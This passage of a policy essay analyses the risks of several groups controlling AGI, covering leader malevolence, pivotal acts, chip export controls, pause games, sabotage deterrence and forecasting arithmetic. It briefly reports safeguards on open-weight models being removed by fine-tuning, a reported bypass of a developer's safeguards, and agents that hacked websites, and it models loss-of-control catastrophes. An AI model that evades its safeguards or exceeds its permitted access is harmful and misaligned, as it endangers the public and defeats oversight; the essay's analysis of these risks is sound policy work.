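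These calculations assume that each controller's chance of being hostile is independent of the others', which seems wrong because the same arms race, ideology or economic crisis could make several hostile at once. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of a calm world in which h is 1 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of a tense one in which h is 21 per cent. The average h is still 5 per cent.

| Ten controllers | Hostility is independent | Hostility depends on whether the world is tense |
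|---|---|---|
| At least one is hostile | 40% | 26% |
| Hostile controllers are in the majority | about 3 in a million | about 1,600 in a million |

Correlation makes it less likely that anything goes wrong, as it does with the fronts that defenders must hold, but it makes a hostile majority about 600 times as likely. Such a majority is still improbable, so the main question remains whether a few hostile controllers can defeat many cooperative ones.

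Hostility, like the fear of surprise attack, can spread between controllers. For example, a movement that loses a war may become more extreme. Each new hostile controller then raises the chance of another, whereas in the tense world above, outside events raise their number. The average value of h would increase as controllers reacted to one another, so the table would understate the danger.

### Who gains control

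A value of 5 per cent is only illustrative. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) considers one reason why h might be higher among leaders than among people in general. It defines malevolence by four traits that often occur together: manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy (which combines callousness with boldness and impulsiveness) and sadism. Hitler, Stalin and Mao seem to have had very high levels of at least some of these traits.

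Althaus and Baumann suggest that malevolent people "might even be overrepresented" among business, military and political leaders, partly because manipulative and narcissistic people often crave power. They caution that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm, and that political instability and extreme ideologies may explain atrocities better than personality does. They also note that some autocracies have produced comparatively benevolent leaders, such as Gorbachev.

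Studies of ordinary workplaces provide better evidence. A meta-analysis of 92 independent samples by Karen Landay, P. D. Harms and Marcus Credé found a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader, according to the abstract in Medical Brief. Landay and Harms write in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that the link was far weaker than media stories suggest and that leaders with these tendencies were slightly less effective. Men with psychopathic tendencies were more likely to become leaders, while women with them were less likely to be rated well as leaders. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a later meta-analysis that also linked psychopathic traits to worse job performance.

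A weak tendency for more malevolent people to become leaders has little effect on how malevolent the average leader is, but a larger effect on the share of leaders who are extremely malevolent. Suppose malevolence follows a bell curve, and call the worst 1 per cent of people malevolent. If leaders scored on average a fifth of a standard deviation higher than everyone else, about 1.7 per cent of them would be malevolent. Repeated competition could increase the share further. If malevolent people were 1.3 times as likely as others to win each promotion, they would make up about 3.6 per cent of those who had won five promotions and 12 per cent of those who had won ten. Nobody has measured such a ratio for people who might control AGI.

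How a society chooses its leaders also affects how likely they are to be malevolent. Althaus and Baumann point out that leaders chosen by lottery or inheritance would be malevolent about as often as everyone else. Democracies plausibly select fewer malevolent leaders than competition without rules does, and revolutions favour people willing to betray and kill. Power also tends to corrupt, so a controller who is cooperative at first may not stay that way.

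*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post that promotes the Foresight Institute's grants for decentralized technology, argues that concentrating power attracts ruthless competitors for it. If this is right, h could be higher with one controller than with many. In the earlier example, ten controllers each had an h of 5 per cent, so the chance that at least one was hostile was 40 per cent. If one hostile controller is enough to cause disaster, a single controller is safer than ten unless its h exceeds 40 per cent. But if the cooperative controllers can restrain a hostile one, ten are much safer, because a hostile sole controller would have no equal to stop it.

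Malevolence is only one source of hostility. Many fanatics are sincere and some are willing to die for others, but they may still want to subjugate everyone who disagrees with them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* uses surveys about support for violence to estimate that perhaps 6 to 12 per cent of people are fanatics, though it calls this highly uncertain. It identifies only three authoritarian states with clearly fanatical governments: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. North Korea is also one of the nine nuclear powers, but one case in nine is a poor basis for estimating h. Governments without fanatical ideologies also start wars of conquest.

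A hostile controller would also be difficult to identify in advance. Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long. Churchill later said that Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler, but that he did not think he was wrong about Stalin. Truman also expected Stalin to keep his agreements. Psychologists mostly measure malevolent traits with interviews and questionnaires, and Althaus and Baumann note that a clever person can lie in both. The most dangerous people may also have enough self-control to avoid any diagnosis or criminal record. A cooperative alliance could therefore admit a hostile member without knowing it.

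### AI that refuses harmful orders

Cooperative controllers would have an important advantage if every AGI refused to help with mass murder or conquest. They would lose little, because they would rarely want to give such orders, while hostile controllers could not use their AGIs for the attacks that made them dangerous.

This advantage holds only if nobody can remove the refusal. A developer that trains its own AGI doesn't have to teach it to disobey the developer, and someone with a copy of the weights can retrain it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers continued to find that a small amount of further training could remove the safeguards of open-weight models. Some found that leaving dangerous material out of the original training data made it harder to train the related skills in later, but an owner with enough expertise could still supply the missing material.

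Refusals have not prevented all misuse of closed models either. The attacker who automated most of a break-in in 2025 used a developer's own service, and a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's models reportedly led to the US restrictions of June 2026. Developers can at least respond to misuse on their own services.

Suppose ten controllers each have a 5 per cent chance of being hostile. If all of them could remove their AGI's safeguards, the chance of at least one hostile controller having an unrestricted AGI would be about 40 per cent. If 80 per cent of controllers could not remove the safeguards, and hostile controllers were no more likely than others to be able to, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. But a hostile controller would look for an AGI whose safeguards it could remove. If all hostile controllers found one, the risk would still be about 40 per cent.

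An AGI's refusals could even favour the hostile side. A cooperative government that kept its AGI's safeguards might find during an attack that the AGI refused to break into the enemy's computers, while its hostile rival's AGI would carry out such attacks. The government could remove the safeguards in emergencies, but a future leader could then use the same method to make the AGI help with a coup.

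AGIs that refuse orders to attack would help more if allies could verify that none of their AGIs would obey an order to attack the others. The allies would then have less reason to fear one another and could share more. A hostile controller could not join without giving up its ability to attack them. Verification would require a reliable way to inspect an AGI's values and to confirm that nobody had replaced it with a copy that would attack, which is harder than training a model to refuse requests.

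### The worlds they would make

A sadistic ruler would probably create the worst world. After the 1944 attempt on his life, Hitler ordered the plotters hanged with piano wire, and his minister Albert Speer recalled that Hitler had a film of their deaths shown repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann imagine a ruler like this with an obedient AGI and the technology to copy minds onto computers. The ruler could live indefinitely and create suffering on an unprecedented scale, with nobody left to intervene. People who give great weight to suffering might consider this much worse than extinction. Few people are both this cruel and able to win control of the world, so a sadist is probably the least likely of these rulers.

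A fanatic might cause as much suffering from a sense of duty. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes about 69 per cent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatics, though it acknowledges that many of its classifications are debatable. The post also reports a survey with 1,084 eligible respondents in six countries. The researchers asked whether people should create hell, if it did not exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent of respondents agreed and also said elsewhere in the survey that the punishment should last forever and that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 per cent did.

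These answers are weak evidence of what people would do, because the questions were abstract, the online samples were not representative, and many participants contradicted themselves. According to the post, no known serious theologian recommends building a hell. But if even a small fraction of these people meant what they said, the wish to inflict extreme punishment would be more common than sadism on Hitler's scale.

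Fanatics would also be hard to reason with after they had won. In the discussion of the post, Althaus wrote that fanaticism can mean drastic disagreements about values with potentially no room for change, trade or compromise. A fanatic might reject nearly every happy future because people in it held the wrong beliefs. Even if fanatics permanently controlled only 1 per cent of the resources humanity could reach in space, they could cause enormous suffering, and other powers might decide that intervening would require too great a sacrifice or was none of their business.

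A selfish ruler could be much less dangerous, because even a little kindness goes a long way when the ruler is extremely rich. Suppose the ruler's wealth is W, and x is the amount given to everyone else. Let a be the weight the ruler gives to everyone else's satisfaction compared with the ruler's own. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling adds the same amount, the ruler chooses x to maximize

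ln(W − x) + a ln x,

and gives away a share a/(1 + a) of the total. A ruler who cared a thousandth as much about the rest of humanity as about himself would give away about 0.1 per cent. If the economy were a thousand times as large as today's, that would be roughly everything the world now produces.

A ruler who cared nothing for others would give them nothing, because AGI would leave him with no need for their labour. A ruler who valued status might prefer others to be poor. If a ruler did share his wealth, people could live comfortably but with no political power and no prospect of getting any. Whether that would be a dystopia depends on the moral theory used to judge it. A selfish ruler might at least accept a bargain, since he has no doctrine that forbids compromise.

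A well-meaning ruler could make a terrible mistake and be too confident to notice it. A reader commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that powers that consider themselves rational and benevolent are also dangerous. The reader's example was Indonesia, where Western powers encouraged and gave intelligence support to mass killings that left between 500,000 and 1 million people dead in 1965 and 1966. A well-meaning ruler with AGI might suppress a harmless movement after mistaking it for a threat to humanity, or fill the universe with minds that seem happy but feel nothing.

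A good ruler can admit mistakes, encourage criticism and give up power, but good intentions might not last. If a ruler had a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a tyrant, the chance would be about 10 per cent over ten years and 63 per cent over a century. How soon the ruler handed power to institutions that could remove a bad leader might therefore matter as much as the ruler's character when they took power.

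## Weighing the proposed responses

If several groups control AGI, some of them may be hostile. Humanity can try to limit how many groups control it through pivotal acts, export controls or a negotiated halt. It can also try to make a world with many such groups less dangerous through deterrence, better defences and AI-assisted bargaining.

### A pivotal act by one project

A pivotal act would stop the spread of AGI by force. Andrew Critch heard the case for this from dozens of people and set it out in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). Proponents argue that AGI could cause extinction unless its makers align it very carefully. They say that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one, so the first group should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware, for example with drones carrying small electromagnetic pulse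 weapons.

Critch accepts the two premises but rejects the conclusion, because the group that builds AGI doesn't have to act alone. Before it reaches AGI, the group will probably develop other startling capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders could then help regulate the technology.

He also thinks that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. A company with such a plan has to hire people who can tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. They will work badly with other institutions and suspect colleagues who disagree, and once they have a powerful technology they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. Some employees will leave and reveal the plan. Rival companies will then fear for their own safety, hurry and take more risks. In terms of the condition for striking first, the leak raises every rival's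 estimate of its chance of being attacked. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* extends the point to states, which might launch a catastrophic attack if a takeover by one project merely looked credible.

Critch wants humanity to have weapons that can disable hardware in an emergency, but he does not want AGI companies to build them. One commenter replied that people who favour a pivotal act already know it would be better for the United Nations to act, but have no way to persuade it. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the commenter wrote. Another suggested that technical and political ability can substitute for each other, but that a realistic plan needs some of both. A group would need nobody's permission if it could build anything, and little technology if it could persuade anyone.

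An obedient AGI would not deceive its owners while carrying out the attack, which removes one of Critch's worries, but his worries about fear and racing remain. There is some evidence for his hope that outsiders will respond to what they see. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, runaway agents became one of the shared dangers facing the United States and China in their talks after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. But alarmed governments might also take over the leading project and carry out the pivotal act themselves.

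### Controlling chips and weights

Export controls and security rules are a slower, legal way to limit how many actors control powerful AI, by restricting access to chips and model weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, includes this kind of nonproliferation alongside deterrence.

The United States had already barred sales of its most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres elsewhere. In November 2026, BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that regulates exports, issued a rule to close this gap (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones (The National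 Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). TechCrunch calculated that it equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

A limit like this seems better at slowing the training of new models than the use of existing ones. Training a large model takes many chips working together, but someone who already has the weights can run separate copies at several unconnected sites with a few hundred chips each.

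Any fixed limit also weakens with time. If better algorithms halve the compute that a given capability requires every nine months, as they did for image classifiers, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 750 after about five years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered universities, small companies and eventually individuals. The policy researcher Helen Toner made roughly this argument in 2025, saying that nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse because it would need ever more intrusive enforcement to keep working.

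Weights are harder to protect than chips because a single theft is enough for them to spread. Suppose thieves have a 3 per cent chance each year of stealing any given developer's best model. With twelve developers, the chance of at least one theft within five years is about 84 per cent; with two, it is about 26 per cent. Nonproliferation is therefore easiest when few groups already have the technology. But tight security also makes it harder for outsiders to audit a model for secret loyalties, and export controls give their targets a reason to develop their own chips.

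### A negotiated halt

A halt would apply to the leaders in AI as well as the followers. Barnett and Scher want governments to first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use it for a coordinated halt to frontier development.

*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), from the group that published the forecast *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, instead recommends a long delay. In its scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan slows the search for better algorithms and requires AI research to be open to the public. According to one commenter, the group expects the plan's treaty to collapse eventually, so it values delay mainly because it lets alignment research get ahead of AI capabilities.

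More obedient machines would not solve Herd's problem, so the delay would help with it only if people used the time to develop value alignment, build defences or agree on who should control a superintelligence.

Several commenters thought the plan was too weak. One argued that researchers who can still talk freely to one another will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that controlling the large data centres would then no longer be enough. He wanted to license researchers and punish them for spreading advanced knowledge, with Chinese officials working in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another commenter asked what would keep such a deal stable, since both governments would then know the efficient algorithm and each could secretly run many superintelligences. Secrecy would also make it harder for the public to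 judge the risks.

The project also describes a Plan S, which one commenter took to mean a delay of more than 25 years. Someone replying for the project said Plan S might be better than Plan A. One contributor preferred a version that restricts the supply of chips and lets algorithms improve slowly, which he thought would often produce a delay of 15 to 30 years by itself. If his version failed, the jump in progress might be less sudden than if governments had held back algorithms while companies kept building data centres. In that case, a single breakthrough or the end of the treaty could release many years of progress at once.

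### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Critics of a halt usually say that no state would keep to one, because whichever state carried on would win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines this claim with a four-variable model of a game in which two states, a leader and a follower, each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause.

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead.
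- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when losing the race costs nothing, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, C, is the harm from a superintelligence that nobody controls. A safe win is worth 1, so a C of 3 means that a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. It falls on both states.
- Uncertainty, σ, is doubt about whether and how anyone can build a superintelligence. The larger it is, the less a lead in capability guarantees victory.

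A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if there is a catastrophe. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, and a winner that paused never does. Roussel and colleagues chose 15 per cent as a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, none of which produced that figure. In the largest survey, which had over 2,700 respondents, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes this bad.

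If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A state improves its odds of winning if it races while its rival pauses. With no gap and a σ of 0.1, its chance rises from 50 to about 82 per cent. The table shows the resulting payoffs for two equal states when W is 1 and C is 3.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.19, 0.33 |
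| A races | 0.33, −0.19 | −0.03, −0.03 |

This is an assurance game. A state that races while the other pauses is more likely to win, but the risk of catastrophe makes racing worth less to it than a mutual pause.

More generally, a state does better to join a rival's pause than to exploit it when

C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))(1 − p) − 1,

where r is the 15 per cent risk from racing and p is the state's own chance of winning if both make the same choice. It takes a higher C to make a state pause while its rival races. The thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Preemption both states race, in Trust they will either both pause or both race, in Subversion the leader pauses and the follower races, and in Safe Harmony both pause. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give these ranges for C.

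| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A modest lead makes a mutual pause harder to reach, because the follower gains more from cutting corners. If the lead is large, the leader becomes willing to pause alone, though the follower may take advantage. A smaller prize makes pausing easier. Between equal states, reducing W to 0.7 lowers the threshold for joining a rival's pause from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ to 0.2 has about the same effect.

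The model shows that racing is not always in a state's interest. It is less helpful for a world of obedient AGI, because the catastrophe it models is loss of control. If better alignment cut the risk from racing to 2 per cent, but racing still improved the odds of winning by the same amount, C would have to be about 18 rather than 1.6 before either of two equal states would join the other's pause. Solving intent alignment would therefore remove much of the selfish reason to stop racing, unless leaders feared war or misuse as much as loss of control.

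C also depends on how leaders see defeat. If a leader thinks life under the enemy is as bad as extinction, W is 1 and losing safely is worth 0, so C is 0 and the leader will race. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, and cite open letters, polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and President Biden's executive order of the same year. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend is less steady than they suggest.

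Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they left out other important features. They model two states that each choose once, and they expect more players to leave less room for a pause. Their model also ends the race when one side builds a superintelligence, but if the technology proliferated, the loser would soon have its own. The paper is a preprint, and two of its writers work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

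### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping have moved only a short way towards the Trust world in 2026. In September they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round that month and scheduled the next for 27 November, according to Taiwan's UDN in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

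The incident channel addresses the fear that could lead to a first strike. If runaway American agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need a quick way to tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. An investor quoted in The Straits Times said the real questions were what the text counts as an incident and who would answer at each end. The channel also can't prevent false assurances, so it will help more with accidents than with a hostile controller that calls its attack an accident.

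Trump and Xi agreed when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This could slow the automated escalation in Critch and Tsimerman's story about drones with programmed red lines. However, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

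In early December, the two militaries were still negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to disagreements within the US administration. Relations have also cooled. Beijing called the new chip rule "economic coercion", and on 1 December it accused Washington of smearing China by warning American companies about doing business there, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

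None of these steps limits what either country may build. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that states deter one another without relying on a treaty, through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking and if necessary by attacking its data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try. The proposal accepts that AI will have several controllers and tries to ensure that none of them would gain from a bid for domination.

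Let x be the chance that sabotage stops a bid in time, G what the bidder gains if it succeeds, and K what it loses if sabotage stops it. The bid pays when

(1 − x)G > xK.

If the gain and the loss are equal, sabotage needs only a better than even chance of working to deter. But a decisive strategic advantage could be worth far more than the data centres lost to sabotage. If the gain is ten times the loss, deterrence fails unless sabotage has more than about a 91 per cent chance of working. Nuclear deterrence doesn't need such high odds, because the attacker stands to lose its cities.

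Sabotage also has to come before the rival has harmed anyone, which makit closer to preventive war than to retaliation. Because AI capability is hard to measure, governments would struggle to time the attack. If they wait too long, the rival wins, and if they act too early, they may start a war over a project that threatened nobody. Barnett and Scher include a world of threatened sabotage among the futures they think carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Analysts at RAND have also questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence.

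The threat could still support an agreement that states already wanted. Roussel and colleagues list the proposal among the mechanisms that might lead two states to a mutual pause. In their Trust world, a state races because it fears pausing while its rival carries on. It would be less afraid if it could stop the rival later.

Deterrence by sabotage works best against a few large, visible projects. It offers little protection from thousands of people who have downloaded an AGI, or from Herd's hidden factories. It also conflicts with better cybersecurity, because a government that plans to hack its rivals' data centres wants to keep software flaws secret and unpatched.

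### Defending before a capability spreads

Other proposals would strengthen defences so that the number of hostile controllers matters less. Instead of relying on nonproliferation, Toner proposes preparing during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the months or years between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its spread to other groups. For hacking, the lag of open models behind the leading ones suggests a buffer of about four to seven months.

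Whether that is enough depends on who has to prepare. Suppose large technology companies repair half of their remaining weak systems every two months, so that 25 per cent remain after four months and about 6 per cent after eight. If hospitals and water companies took a year to repair half of theirs, 79 per cent would remain after four months and 63 per cent after eight. A longer buffer mostly helps defenders who are already quick, and slow defenders need money and staff before it starts.

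This gives chip controls and weight security the more modest purpose of delaying a capability's spread. They may not prevent it forever, but an extra six months could be valuable if defenders used the time. Toner's proposal and nonproliferation are therefore more compatible than they first appear, though controls that delay an attacker could also deprive some defenders of the same tools.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests other ways to strengthen defenders. Engineers can divide software into parts that each have only the access they need, so that an intruder who breaks one part gains little. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, have proved mathematically that its parts stay separate, and autonomous vehicles and other machines protected this way have withstood a test by the US military's research agency DARPA. Governments could also pay rewards for flaws that AI finds.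 The US government could require the National Security Agency to tell American companies about flaws it has discovered or bought, though the agency would have to give up some of its means of attack.

A commenter on Critch's post asked why a safe project in the lead could not protect everyone by supplying vaccines, threatening to shut down any AI that attacked, and helping other groups to compromise. Such a project might also grow faster than its rivals through ordinary trade. The commenter later conceded that a cautious project might not keep its lead, because less careful rivals would spend less time on safety. Even a long lead might not be enough to protect against engineered disease or new weapons developed by a superintelligence.

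### Bargains between AI-assisted rivals

Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued that advanced AI could make cooperation more attractive than conquest. If AI makes the economy vastly larger, each power can become much richer without taking anything from the others.

Suppose two powers each have half of an economy of size 1, and AI could make it a thousand times as large. If they cooperate, each gets 500. If one fights, it gets 1,000 when it wins and keeps only its present 0.5 when it loses. A power that valued every unit of wealth equally would fight whenever its chance of winning was above 50 per cent. If its satisfaction rose with the logarithm of its wealth, it would fight only when

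p ln 1,000 + (1 − p) ln 0.5 > ln 500,

which requires a p of about 91 per cent. Drexler's argument is strong for controllers who mainly want to be safe and comfortable. It is much weaker for a fanatic who wants every star system to follow his doctrine, since for him the last half of the universe is worth as much as the first.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* divides the obstacles to a deal into the difficulties of finding a partner, agreeing on terms and enforcing them, and suggests that AI representatives could reduce all three. Critch and others have studied programs that can read one another's code. If each program can verify how the other will respond, they can cooperate where uncertainty would otherwise prevent it. This could help with Fearon's commitment problem if a government could also prove that the program it showed was the one giving orders to its army.

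A related proposal is to avoid building a single AGI. In Drexler's *Comprehensive AI Services*, many specialized systems do separate tasks, including creating new systems. Together they could do everything an AGI does, with no single agent in charge. This makes it harder for one machine to take over, but it is less clear that it would stop a hostile person, who could order the same services one at a time and combine the results.

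### The trade-off between war and tyranny

Having fewer controllers reduces the number of groups that might start a war or release a pathogen, but it also leaves fewer that could stop a tyrant. A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose each controller adds a risk m of catastrophic war or misuse, while the risk of permanent tyranny is T with a single controller and falls in proportion as the number of controllers, n, rises. If the risks are small enough to add together, the total is roughly

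mn + T/n.

The percentages in the table are invented. In the first column, m is 1 per cent and T is 40 per cent. In the second, better defences have cut m to 0.1 per cent. In the third, courts, audits and other checks on rulers have cut T to 4 per cent.

| Number of controllers | Neither improvement | Better defences | Better checks on rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 22% | 20% | 4% |
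| 6 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 20 | 22% | 4% | 20% |
| 50 | 51% | 6% | 50% |

Better defences help most when many actors control AGI, and better checks on rulers help most when few do. A government that pursued nonproliferation without improving those checks, or published AGI weights without improving defences, could end up worse off than if it had done neither. This model is crude, since a few controllers might divide the world among themselves. The risk of a misuse catastrophe also depends on everyone above a capability threshold, while the risk of conquest depends mainly on the most capable actors.

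Joint control might partly escape the trade-off by putting one AGI under several governments. Suppose five governments share an AGI that acts only when at least four agree, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wanting to abuse it. The chance that at least four want to abuse it is about 0.05 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if one government had sole control. But if each also has an independent 10 per cent chance of voting against a justified action, perhaps because it distrusts the evidence, there will be the two votes needed to block the action about 8 per cent of the time. The governments would also need to be sure that none of them had copied the weights, and they might have only minutes to vote on a response to an attack.

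## Estimating the overall probability

A forecaster can put a number on the whole argument by multiplying four probabilities:

P = g × a × s × u.

Here g is the chance that several groups control AGI before anyone gains a monopoly, a is the chance that attack then beats defence, s is the chance that somebody strikes or loses control of an AGI, and u is the chance that nobody can undo the result because humanity is extinct or living in a permanent dystopia. Each probability after g is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. A complete forecast also needs a date, since a strike by 2040 is less likely than a strike by 2100.

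All the inputs in the next table are inventions. They show how the method behaves and rest on no data or survey.

| Input | Low set | Middle set | High set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several groups control AGI (g) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Attack beats defence (a) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Somebody strikes or loses control (s) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Nobody can undo the result (u) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.15% | 4.2% | 39% |

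The highest result is about 260 times the lowest, although no single input differs by more than a factor of eight. Readers can find out which input matters most by starting from the middle set and changing one value at a time.

| Input changed | Result with the low value | Result with the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Several groups control AGI | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| Attack beats defence | 1.1% | 8.4% |
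| Somebody strikes or loses control | 2.5% | 7.6% |
| Nobody can undo the result | 1.4% | 8.4% |

Halving any input halves the product, so the most important input is the one that people disagree about by the largest factor. That is the balance between attack and defence, closely followed by permanence. The evidence is best for the input that matters least, because researchers can count the companies that train frontier models and measure how far open models lag behind them. Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence would give attackers the advantage, or whether a tyranny could last for a million years.

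### Errors in the multiplication

Suppose a forecaster thinks the low set and the high set are equally likely to be right. The risk is then equally likely to be 0.15 per cent or 39 per cent, so the forecaster's overall estimate should be 19.5 per cent. Averaging the inputs first gives 0.7, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.35, and their product is 6.6 per cent, which is too low.

The averages are misleading because each step that comes true is evidence for the high set. If several groups controlled AGI and attack beat defence, the high set would then be about 14 times as likely as the low one, and the forecaster should put the chance of a strike at 86 per cent rather than 60.

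Dependence can also lower the risk. If attack were overwhelmingly easier than defence, the first group with an AGI would be more likely to gain a monopoly before the others caught up, so g should be lower if a is high. Fear of an irreversible disaster might also make controllers less willing to strike.

The product leaves out catastrophes that do not require every step. A single project could win a monopoly and become a tyranny, or rivals who could not defeat one another could divide the world between them. Suppose, with the middle set, that a monopoly has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent dystopia, and that several controllers have a 5 per cent chance of producing one if attack does not beat defence. The monopoly adds 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 per cent, and the divided world adds 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.05, or 2.1 per cent. The total rises from 4.2 to 9.3 per cent. Whether to blame proliferation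 for the monopoly is partly a matter of definition, but blaming it seems fair if the project seized power because it feared that AGI would spread, which is what Herd came to expect.

Forecasters can also make a likely event look remote by slightly underestimating each of many steps, since middling probabilities tend to sound reasonable. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the EA Forum, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. If a forecaster underestimated each value in the middle set by a fifth, the product would fall from 4.2 to 1.7 per cent. With eight steps, the same error would put the product 83 per cent below its true value.

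Forecasters can also overestimate the total by listing many alternative routes and giving each too high a probability. Ten mutually exclusive routes with a 1 per cent chance each add up to 10 per cent, but a forecaster who gives each 2 per cent will get 20 per cent. Breaking the problem into parts is still useful because it shows where two people disagree, but any bias in the estimates for the parts carries over into the final number.

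### Splitting the future into scenarios

One way to deal with dependence is to estimate the inputs separately for different kinds of future. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers a suitable set of five scenarios, sorted by whether automated research makes AI progress fast or progress levels off, and by whether one dominant actor or several competitors control advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings, but the ten endings are not equally likely, so counting the bad ones would not give a probability.

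Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 30 per cent chance of fast progress with several controllers and a 40 per cent chance of gradual progress with several controllers. Let a, s and u be 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 in the fast world, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 in the gradual one. The fast world adds 6.3 percentage points to the overall probability and the gradual world adds 0.24, so about 96 per cent of the risk comes from the fast world. Someone with these beliefs would learn more from studying the speed of progress than from improving the estimates for the gradual world.

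One of the endings also shows why u needs a separate estimate. In "Decentralised mayhem", a research collective removes the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model in December 2027, and criminals use it for a wave of automated hacking that overwhelms small companies and local governments. American, European and Chinese leaders then ban publishing models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. AI has spread, attackers have had the advantage and somebody has used it, but the world recovers, though it remains wary.

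### What the published estimates measure

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post, gives one person's estimate of how likely each of three outcomes is when superintelligence arrives. In a unipolar outcome, one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future. In a multipolar outcome, no nation has such an advantage until at least the end of the century. The third is an existential catastrophe that destroys or disempowers humanity. The calculation starts with what the leading project tries to achieve.

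| Outcome attempted | Chance of the attempt | Chance that the attempt avoids catastrophe | Contribution to success | Contribution to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar | 2/3 | 1/4 | 17% | 50% |
| Multipolar | 1/3 | 3/4 | 25% | 8% |

The total probability of catastrophe is 58 per cent, and most of it comes from projects that try to win outright. If the leading project were twice as likely to attempt a multipolar outcome as a unipolar one, with the other chances unchanged, the total would fall to 42 per cent. The post argues that a race for dominance leaves little time for safety work and might provoke sabotage or a pre-emptive attack, but it does not derive the fractions from data.

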